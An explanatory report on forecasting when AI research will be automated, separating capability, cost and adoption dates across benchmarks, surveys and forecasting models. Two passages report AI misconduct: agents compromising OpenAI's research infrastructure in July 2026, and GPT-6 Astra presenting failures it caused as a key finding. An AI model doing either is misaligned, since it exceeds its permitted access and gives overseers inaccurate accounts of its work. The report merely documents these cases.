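# Separating technical feasibility from economic adoption when forecasting the automation of AI research

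## What it means for AI research to be automatable, affordable and automated

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI models, from choosing ideas to running and analysing experiments. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026 these labs have handed a growing part of the work to AI, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI. When forecasters predict the automation of AI R&D, they often give the date when AI could do the work, and readers mistake it for the date when AI will do it. The gap between the two dates depends on prices, the supply of chips and how organisations operate.

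Debugging a training run illustrates the difference between research work that is automatable, affordable to automate, and actually automated. A training run is the long computation in which software feeds a neural network examples and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Sometimes a model that has been improving for a week stops improving because of a bug in the code, the data or the machines, and a researcher has to find it.

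*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Debugging is part of the running stage, where researchers rely on rules of thumb and improvised interventions for large runs. OpenAI's description adds a final step, building successful ideas into the company's main training run, and a failure at any step can hold up all the others.

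We can ask whether an AI system can find the bug, whether that costs less than having the researcher find it, whether the lab actually uses AI for this, and whether research as a whole then moves faster. These four questions have separate answers, which often become "yes" at different times.

### Can AI find the bug?

The system would be an agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a multi-step task with limited human direction. A chatbot can suggest likely causes for the stalled run, while an agent can also open the logs, write and run a test, read the result and try something else.

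Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, tested agents on a small version of the problem. One agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 small networks by moving, reordering or changing the sign of up to 3% of the weights. A second agent then had 25 minutes and 50 test runs to restore each network's performance, with no hint that anyone had tampered with it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. It recovered at least three quarters of the loss in 30 or 31 of the networks. No model released before September 2026 did so in more than one.

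The capability date of a task is the first date on which some AI system can do it to the required standard, regardless of cost. If the standard is repairing half of these networks in 25 minutes, the date among the models tested is 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. No tested model has yet met a standard of nine in ten. The date also depends on the time limit. On a subset of nine networks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the loss in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

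None of this shows when fixing the researcher's own bug could be automated. The largest network in the test has 230 million weights and runs on an ordinary processor, and every fault is in the weights. In a large training run, the fault could equally be in a data file or a failing machine. In a setting closer to the researcher's, OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October 2026 its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. However, fixing a run involves more than noticing that it has gone wrong.

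To summarise capability across many tasks, forecasters often use a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes tasks that it has timed people on, gives them to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Such a curve can take the form

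p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b happens to be 1, the model reaches four successes in five only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, so a forecaster who needs reliable work should expect a later date than the headline figure implies.

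*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. An agent would therefore have roughly even odds of finding a bug that would take an engineer three working days, provided the bug resembles METR's tasks. Many parts of research do not resemble those tasks. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, so an agent may finish a 27-hour task in one hour. It does not measure what that hour costs.

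### Does it pay?

Inference is running a trained model to get output. Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that may be a word or part of one, and developers usually charge outsiders per million tokens. The public price is called the API price because customers' software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API). An agent looking for a bug reads long logs and writes many tests, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

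Faro and colleagues put the cost of about 1,600 attempts at roughly $4,000 at API prices, or $2.50 an attempt. At an assumed round rate of $100 an hour, 25 minutes of a researcher's time costs about $42. The comparison is rough because the average mixes cheap, weak models with strong ones, most attempts failed, and there are no human results to compare with the agents'. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that on these toy problems the cost-parity date, when having AI do the task costs no more than having a person do it, arrived at about the same time as the capability date.

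On a large training run, an agent could be able to find a fault but cost far more than an engineer. Suppose the agent finds it only by restarting training from a saved point forty times, changing one thing each time, and each restart uses $2,000 of chip time. The chips alone cost $80,000, on top of the cost of running the agent. An experienced engineer who guesses right on the third restart costs $6,000 in chip time and a few days' salary. The lab would therefore have a strong economic reason to give the task to the engineer, even though the agent can do it.

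However, labs sometimes have good reason to pay more for an agent than for an engineer. Expensive chips may stand idle while the run is stalled, so a lab might well pay ten times the engineer's wage to have the answer by noon. A lab can therefore adopt an agent before cost parity, or long after it.

### Does anyone hand it over?

The adoption date is when an organisation starts routinely using AI to do the task. This date means little unless the forecaster specifies the organisation and the share of the work AI does.

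OpenAI seems to be well along in automating troubleshooting. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell. This evidence is partly anecdotal and comes from a company that sells the agents. Still, a drop in requests for human help is at least a sign that agents have replaced some of the help that people used to give, which a rise in token use alone would not be. The handover is incomplete, since over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and people decide which results to pursue.

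The same bug could occur at a hospital that trains its own small model to read chest scans. The agent can find it for a few dollars. But the logs contain patient data, which the hospital's rules forbid sending to an outside server, and nobody on the staff feels able to review the agent's fix, so the engineer keeps searching by hand. The hospital has passed the cost-parity date but has not reached the adoption date, and a better or cheaper model would do little to bring adoption closer.

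### Does research go faster?

Research acceleration is how much faster AI progress runs because of AI use. It is a different quantity from the amount of AI that a lab uses, and the bug shows why. If bug-hunting takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and agents do it k times as fast, the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. With a share of one tenth and agents ten times as fast, the answer is about 1.10. Even an instant cure for every bug would give only 1.11, because the other nine tenths of the project, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, go at the old speed. The formula is too strict in some respects. A bug caught on the first night may save a month of wasted training, and a researcher with a free afternoon can start a second project.

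Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that a large rise in code output at Anthropic need not mean an equal rise in research speed, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Using AI can even slow work down. The AI tools of early 2025 made experienced developers slower, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses this result alongside the speed-up from newer models.

Agent effort is easily confused with research output. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output". But agent runtime is an input, and some of it is spent on attempts that fail. OpenAI warns in its own post that the overall pace of progress is unlikely to match its usage figures, and names computing power as one of the constraints.

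Measuring acceleration itself requires looking at the models that the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this for one lab. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and fall to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but forecasters should include the range alongside it.

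Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on the same idea. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI, rather than extra computing power, is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also accepts that the rate has doubled. Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power for experiments was not already cancelling the gains from extra research labour, but that it could still limit progress later.

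### Why the adopter matters

Unlike a hospital or a bank, a frontier lab builds the agent, controls the chips it runs on and employs the people who use it. When the agent fails on one of the lab's own bugs, the people who built it work at the same lab and can change it. The lab also doesn't have to pay the API price, although chips running agents can't be used at the same time to train models or serve customers.

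Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups with access to OpenAI's agent Codex. Almost all active OpenAI workers used it every week. In the previous four weeks, 17.3% of active users with accounts at other organisations had used it, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Johnston and colleagues reason that capability alone can't explain this gap, because people would then use the tool in much the same way wherever the same model was available. Part of the gap must come from who the users are, since Codex began as a programming tool and OpenAI employs many programmers. But OpenAI also puts no limit on its workers' use, its management encourages it, and colleagues share what they learn. Use has grown among its legal staff too, with the median employee in a legal role generating 13 times as many tokens a month across Codex and ChatGPT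 in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Even a lab has reasons to hold a model back. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined research with it to more secure environments. The chips allotted to training experiments on that class of model fell by a further 59.2% the following week.

Some argue that frontier labs avoid most of the delay between capability and adoption, because the people who build an agent can use it as soon as it is good enough. Others argue that the cost of running agents, the scarcity of computing power and the need to reorganise work around agents still delay adoption at these labs.

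## Finding out what a forecast already assumes about cost and adoption

Some published forecasts already include a delay for cost or adoption, so forecasters who expect labs to adopt AI slowly can count the same delay twice. For example, a forecaster might read that AI will be able to do a lab's coding in 2029 and add two years for prices to fall. If the 2029 date was for AI that codes more cheaply than engineers, it already includes that delay. Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake, assuming a forecast has a cost condition when it doesn't and so treating a capability date as a cost-parity date.

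The wording of a milestone usually shows which kind of date it is. If AI merely "can" do a task, the price could be anything. If AI can do it "more cheaply" than people, the milestone comes after cost parity, but nobody has to be using the AI yet. If a company "would rather" have the AI than its staff, price, speed and quality all affect the choice. The milestone is an adoption date only if it requires some organisation to be using AI. A forecaster should also check the data behind the forecast, because a trend in actual use already reflects whatever delayed adoption.

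### One survey, two dates

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

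By the survey's wording, neither of these dates includes any time for adoption, so the 69 years between them are not the time employers would take to start using machines that can already do the work. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both had the same cost condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, nonetheless describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

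The answers also put full automation of labor later than high-level machine intelligence, which is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation more cheaply too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but say it would seem to be a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event.

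Respondents asked about tasks were first told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but those asked about occupations were not. The occupations group first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for full automation. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks, and some may have allowed for adoption despite being told not to. Adoption could therefore explain part of the gap, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

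Two other results make it hard to read the gap as purely an adoption delay. First, the dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. If the gap measured how long employers take to adopt machines, researchers would have had to cut their estimate of that time by 35 years in little more than a year. Second, the form of the question had a large effect on the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group put it 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away.

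The survey also contains dates with no cost condition. For 39 individual tasks, including writing and replicating machine-learning papers, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. A forecaster who starts from the date for writing a paper therefore still has to allow for cost, unlike one who starts from the date for the occupation "AI researcher".

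All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. Grace and colleagues published the survey in a journal in October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large survey in early 2026, but the answers are three years old. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the one conducted a year before.

### What "readily" means in Davidson's model

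Davidson's 2023 model, published by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates when AI "could readily perform ~100% of cognitive tasks". The word "readily" includes a cost condition that is easy to miss. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson's shorter account of the work, uses the performance of a human professional as the standard. AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and an organisation that prioritised the change could finish the engineering and reorganisation within a year.

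A forecaster who adds a delay for AI to become profitable is therefore counting that delay twice. The definition limits how long organisations may take to adjust, but the milestone date does not include that time. An organisation that starts reorganising on the day of the milestone could still need up to a year, and one with other priorities could take much longer.

The model starts from an estimate of the computing power that would have been enough to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks, using the methods of 2020. It then projects how fast computing power grows and methods improve, with methods improving faster as AI takes over more research tasks. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. Both ends of that interval are defined by what AI could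 readily do, so it measures how long AI takes to become capable and profitable across the remaining tasks, rather than how long adoption takes.

The same guide puts the median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks at 2045, based on many runs with different inputs. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives the date as 2040 with Davidson's own preferred inputs. The group found that newer data on computing power and methods moved the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simpler model of Davidson's now points to superintelligence in about a year, if AI can drive runaway progress through better software alone. Davidson's definition is still useful to forecasters, but the 2040s dates are outdated.

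### AI 2027's superhuman coder

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the scenario's first major milestone, the "superhuman coder", would arrive. The milestone is reached when an AI company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and those agents finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

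This is far stricter than cost parity. For example, a lab with 200 research engineers that spends $2 billion a year on computing would have to run 6,000 agents on 5% of that budget. That is $100 million, or about $17,000 per agent per year. Since each agent does the work of 30 top engineers, a year of a top engineer's coding would cost the lab about $560. If such an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the agents do the same work for roughly a thousandth of the cost.

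The cost condition is easy to isolate in one of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods. They listed the abilities that agents still lacked, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback, and estimated how many months of progress each would take. For these steps, the agents only had to match human cost and speed. A separate "cost and speed" step covered the move to 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. Lifland's median for this step was 6.9 months, with a range of 1 to 48. Jurkovic's median was 6 months, and forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave 13.5. According to a December 2025 correction, Lifland made a reasoning mistake, and without it the estimate would have been 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

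The cost-parity date for coding can therefore be estimated by moving the superhuman coder date earlier by roughly the length of this step. Adding a further delay for price would make the estimate too late. This adjustment is only approximate, because the step's length assumes the 2024 pace of progress, and the step would take less time if AI were already speeding up research.

The definition requires that the company "could" run the agents, not that it has given them access to its code or changed how its researchers work. Lifland and Jurkovic mention "adoption lag" as a possible slowdown to add but give no figure for it. Faster coding also does not speed up research to the same degree. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but progress in methods only about five times as fast.

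In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, after they allowed for factors outside their models. The AI Futures Project has since replaced both the model and the milestone.

### A company's preference as the test

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to forecasting an "automated coder" that could replace a lab's whole coding staff, and its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. The forecasts then moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

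By then the group was defining the milestone by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an automated coder as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". The definition of a "superhuman AI researcher" has changed in the same way. In April 2025, it had to match the best human researcher and meet the superhuman coder's requirements for speed and numbers. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

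A company making this choice would weigh the cost of the AI, so the milestone includes cost but doesn't set a fixed price. A lab might prefer AI researchers that cost ten times as much as its human team if they produced twenty times as much useful research. This preference also doesn't show that AI is as cost-effective as people on any particular task, since it could be a poor bargain for choosing research directions and still win overall because it is so cheap at running experiments. The choice is between a team with no AI and a team with no people, but a real lab can keep both, so passing the test does not mean that the human researchers leave.

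The November update reports that all its contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. AI 2027 also forecast a superhuman AI researcher for August 2027, but it used the stricter definition, so the update is not simply a return to the original forecast.

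The definition requires only that a company would prefer the AI, but some of the evidence behind the new date comes from actual use. One of the update's methods extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives late 2027. Another extrapolates people's reported productivity gains from AI and gives mid-2028. Both trends already include the time staff took to learn the tools, set them up and trust them, so adding a standard adoption delay for the same lab would count that time twice. A smaller adjustment may still be right if the remaining tasks are harder to hand over than the early ones. The case for adding a delay is much stronger for a lab with less experience of agents, or an organisation outside AI.

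The update also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In July 2026, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. Neither cheaper agents nor faster adoption would have prevented such a delay, so a forecaster needs to allow for these pauses separately.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

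OpenAI's milestones for automating AI research don't include a price. The first is an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, first gave the deadlines for both goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

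Both definitions describe what a system can do. The intern could meet its definition while costing more than a human intern, and before most of OpenAI's researchers used it. Those researchers do use agents heavily, but that is separate evidence about adoption. The intern's definition also omits a success rate, so it is hard for outsiders to tell even when the capability has been reached.

March 2028 is also a company's target, and OpenAI gives no probability of meeting it. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher is a few months earlier, even though its system would make a company willing to do without people and OpenAI's would still work under them. The two groups therefore disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

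### Extrapolating time horizons

The simplest forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks is enough for AI research. If the horizon is now h, the required horizon is H, and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂(H/h)

Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. With an assumed doubling time of four months, models would reach a working month of 160 hours in about 10 months (2.6 doublings) and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 25 months (6.2 doublings). The forecast therefore depends heavily on the required horizon, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. In 2025, Lifland's median for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half, a difference of more than six doublings.

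The date also depends on whether each doubling comes faster than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the setting for this in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the setting. The time horizon also leaves out parts of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

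A time horizon sets no condition on cost. Lifland and Jurkovic added one, counting a task only if the AI did it at least as fast and as cheaply as a person. They noted that this would not have changed METR's results at the time, because METR was spending less on its agents than people would have cost. A forecaster can't assume that agents will still cost less than people on month-long tasks. A date extrapolated from time horizons alone is therefore at best an estimate of when AI will be able to do the work, and the forecaster still has to allow for cost and adoption in full.

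Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Since August 2026, their favourite method has been to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, instead of the trend in time horizons. The speed-up depends on engineers using AI, so their forecast now includes some adoption, where previously it included none.

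The table compares the definitions. "Use" means that some organisation must actually be using AI for the milestone to count.

| Forecast | What must be true at the milestone | Cost included? | Use included? | Adjustment that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence, 2047 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | No | Time to adopt; the answers date from 2023 |
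| Grace and colleagues: full automation of labor, 2116 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | No, though some respondents may have assumed it | Time to adopt, but not the 69-year gap |
| Davidson's 2023 model, 2040 or 2045 | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | Yes: using AI must be profitable | No, but adjustment must be possible within a year | Up to a year for a motivated organisation, longer for others; update the date |
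| Lifland and Jurkovic: superhuman coder, 2030 or 2028 | A lab could run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer, on 5% of its computing budget | Yes, far below human cost | No | Integration at the lab; subtract time to get cost parity |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Yes, as part of the overall choice | Not in the definition, but partly in the data | Little for the lab behind the data, more for others; deliberate slowdowns |
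| OpenAI: research intern, September 2026 | A system can do well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction | No | No | Cost, reliability and share of work handed over |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher, March 2028 | A system can advance AI research under human supervision | No | No | Cost and adoption, plus the chance of missing the target |
| Plain time-horizon extrapolation, date depends on the required horizon | AI succeeds half the time on test tasks of a chosen length | No | No | Reliability, untested kinds of work, cost and adoption |

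## Dividing AI research into tasks and judging which ones AI can do

A single date for the automation of AI research hides large differences between its parts. Agents already watch training runs at OpenAI, while people still decide which results to pursue. To see these differences, a forecaster can list the tasks in the job, rate how far AI can do each one, give each task a weight and add up the results:

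S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a is a task's rating from 0 to 1, w is its weight, the weights sum to 1, and S is the share of the job that AI can do. Economists usually study automation this way. S depends almost entirely on what the ratings mean and where the weights come from.

### Exposure and what it leaves out

The best-known example is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated tasks from across the US economy for exposure, meaning how far AI could do them or speed them up. They took the tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task was directly exposed if a chat window was enough, and went into a separate category if the model would need extra software, for example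 to search a company's files. All other tasks had no exposure.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could at least halve the time needed for about 15% of all US workers' tasks. With extra software, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. About 80% of workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed to such speedups, and about 19% were in occupations where at least half were.

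A task counts as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by at least half, so a job could be 100% exposed and still need half its original human hours. A task where AI saves half the time counts the same as one it does entirely, and a task where it saves 40% doesn't count. The larger headline share is calculated as if the extra software had already been written, and leaves out the cost of writing it. Exposure also doesn't account for the price of running the model or whether any employer uses it. Eloundou and colleagues said that they were not predicting when adoption would happen.

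For AI research, the rubric needs a stricter test than whether AI saves time. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do a task has to judge whether it can do the task to the standard a lab would accept from a researcher, and has to write that standard down before looking at any results.

### A task list for AI research

O\*NET is also a poor source of tasks for AI research. Its closest occupation to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which Epoch AI points out could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. A rater who gives this task a single score has to average over work as different as fixing a typo and inventing a new way to train models.

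In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed a replacement with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and operating finished systems. It has three parts: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that customers use fast and reliable. Monitoring means watching runs as they happen, catching problems and getting runs back on course. Epoch AI divides even this into several tasks, following its rule of splitting any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that need some research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste.

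Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented case, a researcher who has to look after a training run overnight.

| Rating | Epoch AI's description, in brief | Looking after a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher watches the charts alone |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, but the work is unchanged | A chatbot explains an unfamiliar error message |
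| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives | AI writes a script that raises an alarm, and the researcher does the rest |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | An agent investigates each alarm, and the researcher decides what to do |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises | An agent repairs the run and asks for approval before restarting it |
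| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement | The researcher reads about the fault in the morning |

The scale mixes capability with use. A task gets a 0 if people don't use AI for it, so a low score could mean that no agent can do the task, or that one could but nobody has given it access to the cluster. To separate capability dates from adoption dates, forecasters should rate each task twice, once for what the best available agent could do in a fair trial and once for what a named lab has it do. The difference between the two ratings roughly measures the task's adoption gap.

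### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents are strongest on tasks whose results a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of largely software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

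However, a forecaster can't tell which tasks AI can do just by comparing each task's length with the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide to its earlier measurements, describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at the horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. The agent could therefore be useless for a lab's tasks of about that length, if they all happen to be ones it can't do.

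METR also compares the agents it tests with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors. A researcher who has worked on the same codebase for two years may do in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, and an agent without that background is in the newcomer's position. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test.

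The November tests included some work of this kind. Models are improving at it, but from a lower level. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes judgment because there is no answer key. This account is third-hand, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, so it is safer to conclude that useful designs were rare than that there were none. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI R&D, and faster coding is of little use to a lab that can't tell whether its new model is better than the last.

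METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this finding mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the tests before METR approved it. The observations date from September, before METR had seen the much fuller internal evidence behind its October assessment of Anthropic.

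Inventing a new method seems much harder for agents than improving a known one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The test covered only one technique and came before the models released in November, but it is still the most direct evidence here on whether an agent can carry a research project from the idea to the result.

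### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff

Epoch AI's Automation Reports test AI on work that is less specialised than training models but closer to a researcher's ordinary week. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

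Hong and colleagues say that, despite a score of 65%, every one of these pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. An agent can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely meet all of them. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in about 1.3% of attempts. To succeed in half its attempts, it would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some failures take a minute to fix, but the calculation suggests that quality could improve for a long time with few tasks ready to hand over, and that many could then become ready within a short period.

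The mistakes were also the kind that matter in research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its code worked and produced a result that a careless reader could have believed. Agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

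One task, making a basic chart, crossed the threshold. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing it made sense for a test meant to find out what AI can't yet do, but would distort a measure of progress over time. If testers remove each task as soon as AI masters it, the score on the remaining tasks can stay flat while the automated share of the original job rises.

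The newer models did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks in November, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, so a forecaster who relied on the index alone would have expected them to do better.

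Together, these tests support high ratings for writing code, running experiments against a clear measure, and routine data analysis, and much lower ratings for designing evaluations, noticing that an experiment is flawed, and finding new methods. The tests covered only public models or models close to release. Frontier labs also have unreleased models, so AI inside a lab could reach a given capability some months earlier.

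### Crashing waves and rising tides

For tasks that AI can't yet do, the forecaster also needs to know how quickly AI will go from failing to succeeding. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, describe two extremes. In a "crashing wave", AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves more gradually across a wide range of tasks at once. They collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI's performance on tasks from their own jobs, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. Their results, from March 2026, show substantial evidence of rising tides and little evidence of crashing waves, which they contrast with METR's work.

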